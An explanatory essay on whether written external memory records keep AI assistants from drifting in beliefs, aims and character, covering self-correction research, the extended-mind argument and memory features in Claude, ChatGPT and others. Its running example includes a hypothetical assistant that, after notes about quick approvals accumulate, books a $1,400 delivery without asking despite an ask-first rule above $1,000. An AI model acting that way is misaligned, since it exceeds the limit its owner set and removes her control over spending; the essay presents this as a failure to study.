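# Can a written external record keep an AI assistant from drifting?

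## What is an external record, and what counts as drift?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software that passes messages along, runs tools and keeps files. The model itself retains nothing from one day's work to the next, so the software saves information outside the model and supplies it again later. An external record is this saved information, usually text that a person can also open and read. An entry is one item in the record, such as a fact, a preference, a rule or a summary.

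Over months of use, an assistant can drift, meaning that its beliefs, aims or character gradually shift without good reason. A written record spares users from repeating themselves, and it might also limit drift by giving the assistant something to check itself against, although it can also carry a mistake from one month into the next.

Suppose an assistant is managing a home renovation. It collects quotes, books the plumber and the electrician, and tracks spending. In week two, the owner explains that she has $60,000 in all, including a $10,000 reserve for surprises. The assistant adds the two figures and saves the entry "Total budget: $70,000", and nobody notices the mistake.

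### Why each session starts blank

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. Developers adjust the weights in large rounds of training before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, explains that praise or correction during a chat doesn't change them. One technical reason is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart gives a practical reason in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He argues that customers trust a model because it behaves today as it did yesterday, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for each user.

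A model can draw only on its weights and its context window, which is all the text it can refer to while writing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this to working memory and gives a size of up to a million tokens (word fragments) for the company's recent models. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, every request to a model is "independent and stateless", so software has to resend the earlier messages with each new one to keep a chat continuous.

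A session is one continuous stretch of conversation or work that begins with a new context window. If the owner closes her chat on Tuesday and opens a new one on Friday, the model on Friday has the same weights but none of Tuesday's text.

Even with a larger context window, an assistant would need an external record to carry text from one session to the next. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimists' case that if six months on the job fitted into the window, nobody would need to update the weights from experience. But software would have to reload those six months of text from a saved file, which is an external record. Long windows are also unreliable, and Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory,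 cites a benchmark of 100 long conversations on which even models with million-token windows got worse.

The other alternative is to write new facts into the weights, which some research systems do with small add-on modules that change during use. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks: nobody can point to the place in the weights that holds a given fact, deleting it is difficult, and each new fact requires a round of training. Ding and colleagues found no system in this group that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and undo that update. Much of the case for keeping the record in readable text is that the owner can open the file and change $70,000 to $60,000, and she has no comparable way to edit the weights.

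### From writing to use

With the weights frozen, the record is where learning happens. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this as an update rule:

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the stored state, e for the experience gained in round n, and U for the update, which changes s but not θ. So if an assistant consistently behaves differently across sessions in week ten than in week two, the cause is what it stored or what people now send it, unless the company has since replaced the model or changed the software.

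An entry passes through five steps on its way from one session to another.

1. **Write.** The assistant, the software or the user turns part of what happened into an entry. In week two this is the line about $70,000.
2. **Store.** The software saves the entry in a file or a database, where it remains after the window empties.
3. **Select.** In a later session the software or the model picks the entries that seem to matter. In week six the owner asks about kitchen quotes, and a search for "budget" finds the line.
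4. **Load.** The software copies the selected entries into the context window, where they sit as text among other text.
5. **Use.** The model produces its answer or action with the entry in view. It recommends a kitchen that fits a budget of $70,000.

Anything the assistant then writes down about the kitchen also becomes an entry, and the cycle repeats. Products differ in who carries out each step and how much they load.

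Ding and colleagues describe a longer cycle, with a check between writing and storing and later steps for updating, deleting, auditing and undoing. Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 deal with retrieving entries and 200 with writing them, but only 87 with checking them and 27 with undoing their effects. They call their collection a scoped map and don't claim it is complete, so the exact numbers matter less than the overall pattern, which is that the field knows far more about writing and retrieving entries than about whether those entries should be kept.

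There is little doubt that an external record can help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an assistant with frozen weights a memory of past verdicts on its work and of the corrections made afterwards. With Mistral Large as the model, the assistant succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Its lessons came from feedback on results, which is a better source than an assistant's own opinion of its work. But Ding and colleagues report that some systems designed to learn from experience ended up, over long periods, performing worse than the same kind of system with no memory.

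### Three forms of drift

Drift is a gradual change in an assistant's beliefs, aims or character that no new evidence or authorised instruction justifies. This definition doesn't require settling whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat what a model states when asked, or what its choice of action implies, as a belief, and an observer can record both.

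Beliefs drift when they move away from the facts. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this memory drift and traces much of it to repeated summarising, since each round drops some detail. Suppose the owner says she would like an oak floor if the price allows. A week later, the assistant summarises this as "she prefers oak". When it summarises that summary, it writes "she wants an oak floor", with no mention of the price.

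Beliefs can also shift within the context window, before anything reaches the record. Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them debate or read at length, and then asked the same question again. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety requests. When models read long texts on political subjects, the shifts were smaller, at 13.5 percent for GPT-5, 18.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.2 percent for Grok 4. When GPT-5 did its own web research, the shift was 1.7 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three. People quote the debate figure, but in that test another model was trying to persuade GPT-5, and the questions differed from those in the reading test, so the gap between the two results does not isolate the effect of persuasion. The figures are also imperfect measures of drift because they count every change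 of answer, including any that a good argument justified.

An assistant's aims drift when they move away from its instructions. For example, an owner might tell her assistant to ask before committing her to anything above $1,000. She approves each request within minutes, the assistant's notes about quick approvals pile up, and by week twelve it books a $1,400 delivery without asking. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* uses the term goal drift for behaviour that departs from the original instructions because of biases built up in memory. Something similar happens within a single conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of dialogue, perhaps because the growing conversation outweighed the instruction at its start.

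An assistant's character drifts when it moves away from its description. At the start of each session, many assistants load an identity file, a stored text that sets out their role, character and standing rules. The renovation assistant's file might include a rule to state bad news plainly, but after three months of friendly chat its warnings about the damp in the back wall might still soften. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes assistants that lose their specified voice and values over a long session while their answers remain technically adequate, which makes the change easy to miss. Drift varies between models. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through long coding sessions and found that some drifted almost at once and one hardly drifted.

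The three forms of drift reinforce each other. An assistant that has come to believe the budget is larger than it is will also pursue a more expensive renovation and see less bad news to report plainly.

### Justified change and single mistakes

In week nine the owner takes out a loan and raises her limit to $75,000. The assistant should now change its belief about the budget. The size of a change therefore doesn't show whether it is drift. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) calls a change in belief a revision when new evidence causes it, and drift when the model's own bias causes it without new evidence. The paper studies how well models follow users' changing opinions, but the distinction also applies to an assistant's own beliefs.

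The test covered 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart. Between sessions, a user's view might hold steady, change on new evidence, contradict an earlier statement, or come under pressure from the conversation alone. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, but the pattern in their results is still useful. Models that adapted readily to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that kept to the facts missed legitimate changes of mind. An external record could easily have the second fault, because a file that nobody ever changes would prevent learning as well as drift.

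The word "authorised" also matters, because the authority to raise the budget belongs to the owner. If a contractor emails the assistant to say that the owner has agreed to spend more, the budget should stay the same, at least until she confirms it. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a change is authorised, since people think aloud. An offhand "we could probably go a bit higher" is weak evidence that the owner has decided to raise the budget, and two careful readers of the same conversation might disagree over whether the assistant should have updated it.

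The wrong sum in week two is a mistake but not yet drift. If the assistant had made it in a passing reply, it would have disappeared when the session ended. Ding and colleagues observe that lasting memory turns such temporary problems into long-lived ones. In week six, the assistant recommends the more expensive kitchen because the budget seems to allow it. In week eight, it summarizes that choice by noting that the owner is comfortable with premium finishes. By week ten, it no longer brings her the cheaper tile samples. Each step follows reasonably enough from the previous entry. *Agent Drift* (2026) lists this loop, in which an assistant's outputs become its later inputs, as one of three proposed causes of drift.

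Anyone who reviewed the week-ten session alone would find little to object to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in what it calls alignment drift, which builds up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without an anomaly in any single one. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but it treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because real use may vary much more or much less than the simulations. To see drift, someone has to compare the assistant's current behaviour with its behaviour at an earlier point.

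### What has to hold for a record to help

An external record supplies that earlier point, but it helps only if the entry is true, the right entry reaches the context window, and the assistant acts on it. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold about 73% of the time.

The week-two entry was false when it was written. An entry can also start out true and become false later. A correct entry of $60,000, for example, would have become false when the loan came through.

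Choosing the right entry gets harder as the record grows. Suppose the owner spots the error in week seven, and the assistant adds an entry with the right figure but leaves the old one in place. A search for "budget" now finds both entries, and the assistant may load the wrong one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns of this kind of noise in memory stores that nobody maintains. A correct entry can also be loaded for the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding assistant that learns a repair rule from one type of bug and later loads it while working on another type.

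An assistant may also fail to use what the record contains. The correct figure may be in its context window, yet the assistant goes along with an owner who has fallen in love with an expensive kitchen. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that the company's coding assistant treats stored instructions as "context, not enforced configuration" and may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. Standard tests of search quality do not catch this problem because they measure whether the right document came back but, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out, not whether the assistant used it correctly. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark of assistants that handle both images and text, in which better storage did not improve task performance.

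Some of these failures do more harm than others. If the assistant never retrieves a true entry, or retrieves it and ignores it, the owner is about as well off as she would have been with no record. If the assistant retrieves a false entry and follows it, she is worse off. Without the line about $70,000, the assistant would have had to ask her in week six what she could spend.

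## When can checking against a record correct an error?

Suppose that in week six the assistant does check the budget before it recommends a kitchen. It opens the record and finds "Total budget: $70,000", which matches the figure it was about to use. That figure is still $10,000 too high. The two were certain to match because the assistant had taken its figure from that entry.

Checking against a record adds information only to the extent that the record can be right when the assistant's current reasoning is wrong. If both contain the same mistakes, they will agree, and the assistant may be wrongly reassured.

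### What agreement is worth

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular kitchen fits the budget, and assume that either answer is equally likely beforehand. The assistant's own reasoning answers such questions correctly 80% of the time, and so does some second source. Assume also that the two are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are then right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong sources agree with each other, and the sources agree in 68% of cases altogether. When they do, the chance that they are right is

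$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

If the second source is instead a copy of the assistant's own earlier conclusion, and the assistant's present reasoning repeats that conclusion, the two always agree. Their shared answer is right 80% of the time, the same as before the check. Many records are partly independent. If the record copied the conclusion in half of all cases and was independent in the rest, an answer on which both sources agreed would have about an 86% chance of being right.

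| Second source | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| A copy half the time | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Always a copy | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A second source can correct the assistant only when the two disagree. If an assistant that is right 80% of the time disagrees with an equally reliable, independent source, each is equally likely to be right, so the assistant's confidence should drop to 50%. That is a reason to stop, but the assistant needs a third source to choose between the answers. A more reliable second source can be enough on its own. If that source is right 95% of the time, it is right and the assistant wrong in 19% of all cases, and the assistant is right and the source wrong in 4%. The source is therefore right in about 83% of disagreements, so the assistant should accept its answer.

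Sources kept in different places can still lead to the same mistakes. If the software had kept the owner's original message, the same model could reread it in week six and add the reserve to the total a second time. The useful measure is how often the record is right when the assistant is wrong. In the example, this is 80% for the independent source and zero for the copy. Nobody has exact percentages for a real assistant.

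### The newspaper and the notebook

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a well-known version of this argument. In section 265, a speaker is unsure when his train leaves and checks his memory by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein answers that the picture can confirm the memory only if the picture itself can be tested. Otherwise the speaker is like someone who buys "several copies of today's morning paper" to make sure that its reports are true. Writing things down does not necessarily help. In section 258, a man writes "S" on a calendar whenever a certain sensation returns, but he has only his own impression to judge whether he is using the sign correctly.

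Wittgenstein was writing about how words for private sensations could have a meaning, and an assistant's record differs from an imagined timetable because other people can open it. The newspaper comparison still applies, except that a second copy of the paper can reveal a smudged digit in the first. It cannot reveal that the reporter got the story wrong. Similarly, an assistant can check the record and find that it has misquoted its entry as $75,000, but it cannot find out that way that $70,000 was the wrong sum.

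In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, in his notebook and walks there. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory.

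Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because of four features. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously endorsed the information in the past. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary. None of the four requires the entry to be true. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who mistakenly wrote that the museum was on 51st Street and walks there.

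Otto's notebook works as memory because he accepts its entries automatically, but this also keeps it from working as a check on his beliefs. Clark and Chalmers treat Otto and his notebook as a single system, in which reading an entry is like information moving within a brain. On that view, Twin Otto needs something outside that system, perhaps a street sign, to discover his mistake. Likewise, the more automatically an assistant relies on its record, the less likely it is to question an entry.

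The philosopher Brie Gertler calls the claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain the more contentious part of the argument. One published objection is that Otto has to perceive his notebook, as he would a street sign, whereas Inga has direct access to her memory. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the notebook lies outside the system, which is the point in dispute. Whoever is right about belief, someone who reads an entry can doubt it and ask where it came from. An assistant could do the same, since it receives its entries as text.

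### How well models review their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. The models either worked unaided or had help from software that compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as they matched. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one unaided round and 89.0% after two, but rose to 97.5% with the software. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one unaided round, but rose to 89.7% with the software. The design favours outside help because the software ends the review before the model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

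Huang and colleagues also collected several fresh answers from GPT-3.5 to each mathematics problem and took the most common one. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. The newspaper comparison therefore fits fresh attempts only partly, because each attempt contains some random errors of its own, which a vote can cancel. But nine fully independent attempts would have reached at least 96%, so the attempts still shared many errors. An assistant that rereads one stored answer gets none of the benefit of voting.

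Those models are long out of date, but later ones also struggled. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the feedback listed the checklist items an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Few records could be as exact as the grader's own list. Still, the result suggests that strong models can fix a fault once it is pointed out, and Lee and colleagues identify finding the fault as the main obstacle.

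Unaided review sometimes works. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on competition mathematics in the same research, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. But in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test on materials science, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where more of the first answers were right and so could be made worse. *MatSciBench* attributes the failures to how checking a solution often takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it. A gap in that knowledge would then affect both the answer and the check. Stronger models are also not necessarily better at reviewing their own work. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose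 errors were deeper.

A model's earlier answer can also make it overconfident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview favoured answers they had already chosen, which raised their confidence and made them less likely to change those answers. In the calculation above, a copy should leave confidence at 80%. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, so an assistant might abandon a correct answer too readily when an outside source contradicts it.

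Starting a new session might help a model catch errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) identified a "blind spot" in which models miss errors in their own output but correct identical errors in text from elsewhere. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without extended reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing work in a separate session, where it arrives as outside text, but did not measure whether this removes the blind spot. An entry from an external record also arrives as outside text, so a model might examine it more critically than its own words in a continuing chat.

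### When the record contains the mistake

Recent evidence on whether a record helps is discouraging. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, drew on six months in which senior researchers supervised AI agents on 26 scientific projects and repeatedly corrected their plans. They turned these corrections into 248 choices between an agent's original plan and the corrected one. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, made these choices with and without the project record, which contained the code, experimental logs and progress notes from before the correction. On average, the models picked the corrected plan 39.2% of the time with the record and 55.8% without it, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

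In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of programming problems. According to a progress note, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Nobody had verified this, and the scoring software had skipped the step that extracts the answer. Claude Opus 5 treated the note as established and chose to repeat the test with a larger model. In another case, an agent had fixed four of the six parameters in a cloth simulation at zero in every run, although no measurement supported that value. Its next plan kept the zeros. The agent had repeated a single choice across all the runs, which made each run in the record look like a precedent.

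The average score rose modestly from 39.2% to 44.0% after one unaided review, then fell to 42.3% after a second. The first review corrected 422 wrong choices and introduced 302 new errors, while the second corrected 264 and introduced 305.

These figures do not show how often records mislead agents in ordinary research, because Sun and colleagues kept cases on which the models' responses had varied. GPT-6 Astra's decline, from 63.7% to 59.5%, could be due to chance. A long record may also distract a model even when its contents are sound. Thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who were new to the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time when they had the record and an AI assistant available. They were not tested without the record, so it is hard to say how much it helped them, but it clearly did not prevent a careful reader from choosing the better plan.

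### Can a readable file drift?

The strongest argument for plain text files is that such a reader can inspect them. OpenJarvis, an open-source project for a personal assistant, keeps its memory in three text files, which cover how the assistant should behave, facts about the user, and the user's role and circumstances. The assistant reads all three at the start of every conversation. OpenJarvis' *Memory That Doesn't Reset* describes a user who mentioned a shellfish allergy once in April and received restaurant advice in July that took it into account. He can read everything in the files in 30 seconds, move them to another computer, or delete a line and be sure that the memory is gone, all of which is harder with a store that only software can search.

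The project also claims that its memory "can't drift", because a search system may retrieve the wrong memory unnoticed, whereas readable text shows exactly what it contains. This is a fair point about how entries reach the model. When the software loads every line, no search can pick the wrong one, and the user can see what the assistant will be given.

But the assistant writes to these files itself, whenever it learns something that seems worth keeping, and the contents can gradually become inaccurate through edits that each seem plausible. An entry such as "Total budget: $70,000" is easy to read, but the reader has to check another source to find out whether it is true.

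The owner knows what she can spend, so she would probably spot the error in the budget at once. But she has to look, and the files in the OpenJarvis example come to about six kilobytes, or roughly a thousand words, which she could only skim in 30 seconds. She also has to know the answer. If an entry states that the electrician has a licence, reading it more carefully will not tell her whether that is true, and someone has to consult the licensing register. Software can sometimes make this kind of outside check, as GitHub Copilot does when it compares an entry with the code that the entry cites. Testing new entries only against old ones does not replace an outside check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that such a rule helped false entries that were already in the majority.

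### Mistakes made after the entry

A self-written record cannot correct a mistake that the assistant made before writing the entry, but it can correct one that came later. Suppose again that the original conclusion was right 80% of the time and that the assistant stored it unchanged. Over the following weeks, repeated summaries and long conversations reverse the assistant's working belief in 10% of cases, with no new evidence. The working belief is now right only 74% of the time:

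$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

If the assistant's working belief differs from the entry, the belief has reversed since the entry was written. The entry is then right 80% of the time and the working belief 20%, so going back to the entry restores the original accuracy. It cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because the record contains only what the assistant knew when it wrote the entry.

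If later summaries drop the condition the owner attached to wanting an oak floor, anyone who compares them with the first version can see that it is missing. This works only if the first version still exists, so it fails when an assistant overwrites its old summary each time it writes a new one.

Going back to the entry is also wrong when the change was justified, as it was after the owner's loan. The assistant needs to know why its belief changed, or ask the owner.

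A fixed entry can be more useful for checking aims than for checking facts. The owner's instruction to ask before committing her to anything above $1,000 is the standard the assistant has to meet, so no outside source has to confirm it. If the record keeps her exact words, a check against it clearly shows that the assistant broke the instruction by booking a $1,400 delivery without asking, unless she has since changed the rule. If the assistant paraphrased her and left out "ask before", the same check could make the booking look acceptable.

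## How do current assistants store and read their records?

The owner's rule about asking before any commitment above $1,000 is useful as a standard only if the record keeps her words and the software shows them to the model. Products differ on both counts. In some, the user writes the entries. In others, the assistant takes notes as it works, or a background process rewrites a whole profile between chats.

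### Files, embeddings and dated facts

The simplest format is a text file, which the owner can read and correct herself. But finding an entry gets harder as the files grow. Either the software loads every file, or the model has to choose which files to open based only on their names.

A database searched by similarity handles thousands of entries more easily. The software converts each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the new question in the same way and scores every entry against it, often by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

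$$\text{similarity}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

Here q is the embedding of the question and e is the embedding of the entry. A score near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction, and the software loads the few entries with the highest scores. "Total budget: $70,000" and "Total budget: $60,000" differ by one digit, so they get nearly the same score regardless of which is true. An entry about the bank approving a loan might score lower than both, even though it changes the answer. People can usually still read the entries, but they can't easily tell from the numbers why the software loaded one entry and not another.

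A graph of dated facts stores each fact as a link between two things, along with the period when it was true. One "has budget" link might connect the renovation to $60,000 from week one to week nine, and a second might connect it to $75,000 from week nine on. To find the current budget, the software picks the "has budget" link with no end date. It can also look up what the budget was in week six, when the assistant recommended the kitchen.

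Some graphs keep a second date, for when the software received the fact, which makes it possible to tell a correction from a change. If the owner points out the wrong sum in week seven, the record shows that $60,000 was true all along but entered late. When the loan later comes through, the record shows the date $60,000 stopped being true. The drawback is that a model has to break ordinary speech into links, which is hard to do with a phrase like "an oak floor if the price allows". The accuracy of the dates also depends on whoever entered them.

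### One entry in Anthropic's memory tool

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a feature for developers who build their own assistants on Claude. The feature gives Claude a directory of text files that remains after the session ends. Claude requests each operation on the files, and the developer's application carries it out on storage that the developer controls, then returns the result as text.

The tool has six commands. `view` lists a directory or shows a file, `create` makes a file, `str_replace` swaps one passage for another, `insert` adds text at a given line, and `delete` and `rename` do what their names suggest. When a developer turns on the tool, Anthropic's servers also add an instruction telling Claude to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment.

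Suppose the renovation assistant runs on this tool. In week two, Claude asks for a new file containing the budget, and the application replies that it created the file successfully. It would have given the same reply for $60,000. By week seven, the file might look like this:

```
/memories/renovation.md

1  Total budget: $70,000
2  Ask before committing the owner to anything above $1,000
3  Kitchen: recommended the premium range, fits the budget (week 6)
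```

That week the owner mentions that her $60,000 already includes the reserve. Claude has begun the session by viewing the directory, which shows only file names and sizes, and then the file itself. It now requests an edit:

```
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "/memories/renovation.md",
  "old_str": "Total budget: $70,000",
  "new_str": "Total budget: $60,000, including a $10,000 reserve"
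}
```

The application searches the file for the old passage. If the passage isn't there word for word, Anthropic recommends that the application refuse the edit. If it occurs twice, the application should refuse again and list the line numbers, so that Claude has to specify which one it means. Here it occurs once, and the edit goes through:

```
/memories/renovation.md

1  Total budget: $60,000, including a $10,000 reserve
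2  Ask before committing the owner to anything above $1,000
3  Kitchen: recommended the premium range, fits the budget (week 6)
```

The exact-match rule protects against editing the wrong line, but it would have let Claude replace a true figure with a false one. Line 3 still describes the premium kitchen as within budget, because Claude asked to change only line 1. If another file also contained the $70,000, that copy would also remain unchanged.

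The file no longer contains the old figure. Anyone who opens it in week ten will see a correct budget but no sign that the assistant worked from a different one for five weeks, which they would need to know to reconsider the kitchen. The application holds the files, so a developer could save a copy before each edit, but the basic tool doesn't require it.

Developers who hold the files can also add checks. Anthropic suggests stripping out sensitive data before saving a file, limiting how large files can grow, and periodically deleting files that Claude hasn't opened in a long time. Deleting old files keeps the directory tidy, but an entry that rarely comes up can still be important. A note that a gas pipe runs behind the north wall might go unread for months until somebody wants to drill there.

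The advice is more demanding for software projects that run over many sessions. In the first session, Claude should set up a progress log and a checklist of features. In each later session, it should read both at the start and update the log before the end. It should mark a feature complete only after a test of the whole feature shows that it works. The owner could similarly ask the assistant to record the damp wall as repaired only after a moisture reading, but there is no such test for most notes about a renovation or a person.

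### What Claude Code loads at the start

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, keeps two records. CLAUDE.md files contain instructions and are meant for the user to write, although Claude can draft or add to them on request. Auto memory contains notes that Claude writes for itself, such as commands that worked, causes of past bugs and preferences it has noticed. Auto memory is on by default, and Claude decides what to save.

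The software loads the main CLAUDE.md files in full at the start of each session. For auto memory, Claude keeps an index file, MEMORY.md, and moves details into separate files by topic. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the topic files when it thinks it needs them.

The 25-kilobyte limit is tighter than space alone would require, since 25 kilobytes of English is about 6,000 tokens, well under 1% of a million-token window. Anthropic also advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Loading everything ensures that every rule is in Claude's context, but each rule has a little less effect as the file grows.

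Loading on demand avoids that, but Claude has to recognise that there is something to look up. Suppose the owner's assistant keeps a topic file on the electrician, with a note that he is not allowed to work on the old fuse box. If a request to "get the lights in the hall sorted" doesn't lead the model to open that file, the note has no effect. An index helps only if its one-line description of the file, which the model also wrote, is good.

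Where a rule is stored also depends on how the user phrases her request. By default, Claude Code uses auto memory for anything she asks it to remember. To get a rule into CLAUDE.md, she has to name that file in her request or edit it herself. So a standing rule that she mentions in passing can be stored with the notes that Claude reorganises, perhaps in a topic file that doesn't load at the start of a session.

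CLAUDE.md offers a modest defence against drift within a long session. When a conversation outgrows the context window, Claude Code can compact it by replacing the earlier messages with a summary. The software then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back in the window unchanged, so the rules in it return in the user's own words after each compaction. According to Anthropic, an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear at this point.

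Anthropic recommends using a hook for any rule that must hold regardless of what the model does. A hook is a command that the software runs at a fixed point. An owner could ask a technical friend to make the payment software block any payment above $1,000 until she approves it. She would then depend much less on the model reading and following line 2.

Auto memory stays on the machine where Claude wrote it, so a laptop and a desktop can build up different accounts of the same project. *Your AI assistant’s memory should belong to you* (2026) describes a user who found seventeen memory files in one directory and eighteen more in five others, all on a single computer. Some were duplicates, and some held useful material that existed nowhere else. The user now treats these notes as raw material for a project record kept under version control, and follows that record whenever the two disagree.

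### ChatGPT and the Claude app change places

OpenAI's first memory feature, saved memories, launched in April 2024. It wrote entries during the chat and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI concedes in *Dreaming* that this could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The entries also went out of date because the software wrote them only when a conversation prompted it to.

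In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and works out what to keep. For a year it ran alongside saved memories and was never good enough to replace them. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that a new version was released on 4 June 2026, first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, so it could extend the process to them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaces a list of separate facts.

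Five weeks later Anthropic made nearly the opposite change in its consumer app. Until then, Claude's memory had been a summary that the software rewrote daily. On 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), individual, categorised entries replaced the summary, and Claude began reading and updating them during conversations. In August Anthropic extended this memory to Cowork, its product for longer office tasks (*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). The entries are now short files sorted by topic. The user can edit them, and if a deadline changes in one conversation, Claude has the new date in the next.

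The choice matters for drift because it determines whether the owner is present when the assistant writes. In a chat, the assistant can ask her whether her $60,000 includes the reserve, and she may notice a wrong figure as it comes up. But the model also has to answer her question about tiles, and it sees only one conversation. A background process can compare months of chats and pick up details she mentioned but never asked the assistant to remember. But it runs while she is away, so it has to resolve any ambiguity without her.

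Repeatedly rewriting a profile also risks losing details such as the owner's condition on the oak floor. The process can recover them if it returns to the original chats each time instead of working mainly from its last profile. OpenAI describes dreaming as drawing on chat history, which is the safer approach, though a model still has to choose what to leave out.

Dreaming also updates entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026." This fixes a common annoyance, but the new sentence is inferred from the date. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the update turns an outdated plan into a false statement about the past. In the renovation, "the plumber starts on Monday" could turn into "the plumber has started" when nobody came. A careful process would write that the plumber was due on Monday,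 which is true whether or not the plumber came.

A person who uses several products from one company may still have several records. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Claude Code was not part of the August change, so its notes remain separate. Claude can also search a user's old conversations, which Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* presents as a different function from memory. If something leads Claude to search, it might find the owner's original message about her $60,000 even when the memory entry is wrong.

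### Rewriting without losing the old version

Overwriting keeps a record short and leaves one current value for each fact. An append-only store, from which nothing is removed, keeps the evidence of how the record developed, but it holds both old and new values, so the software has to work out which applies. Anthropic's newest system for developers combines the two approaches.

The system belongs to Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents (assistants that carry out long tasks with tools) on its own computers. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, dates the public beta of its memory to 23 April 2026. The agent edits text files much as it does with the memory tool, but every change creates a permanent version of the entry, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. In the renovation example, the current file would contain only $60,000, while the history would contain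 both figures and the edit that replaced $70,000 with $60,000. Someone could restore the old text or trace which decisions the assistant made while the figure was $70,000.

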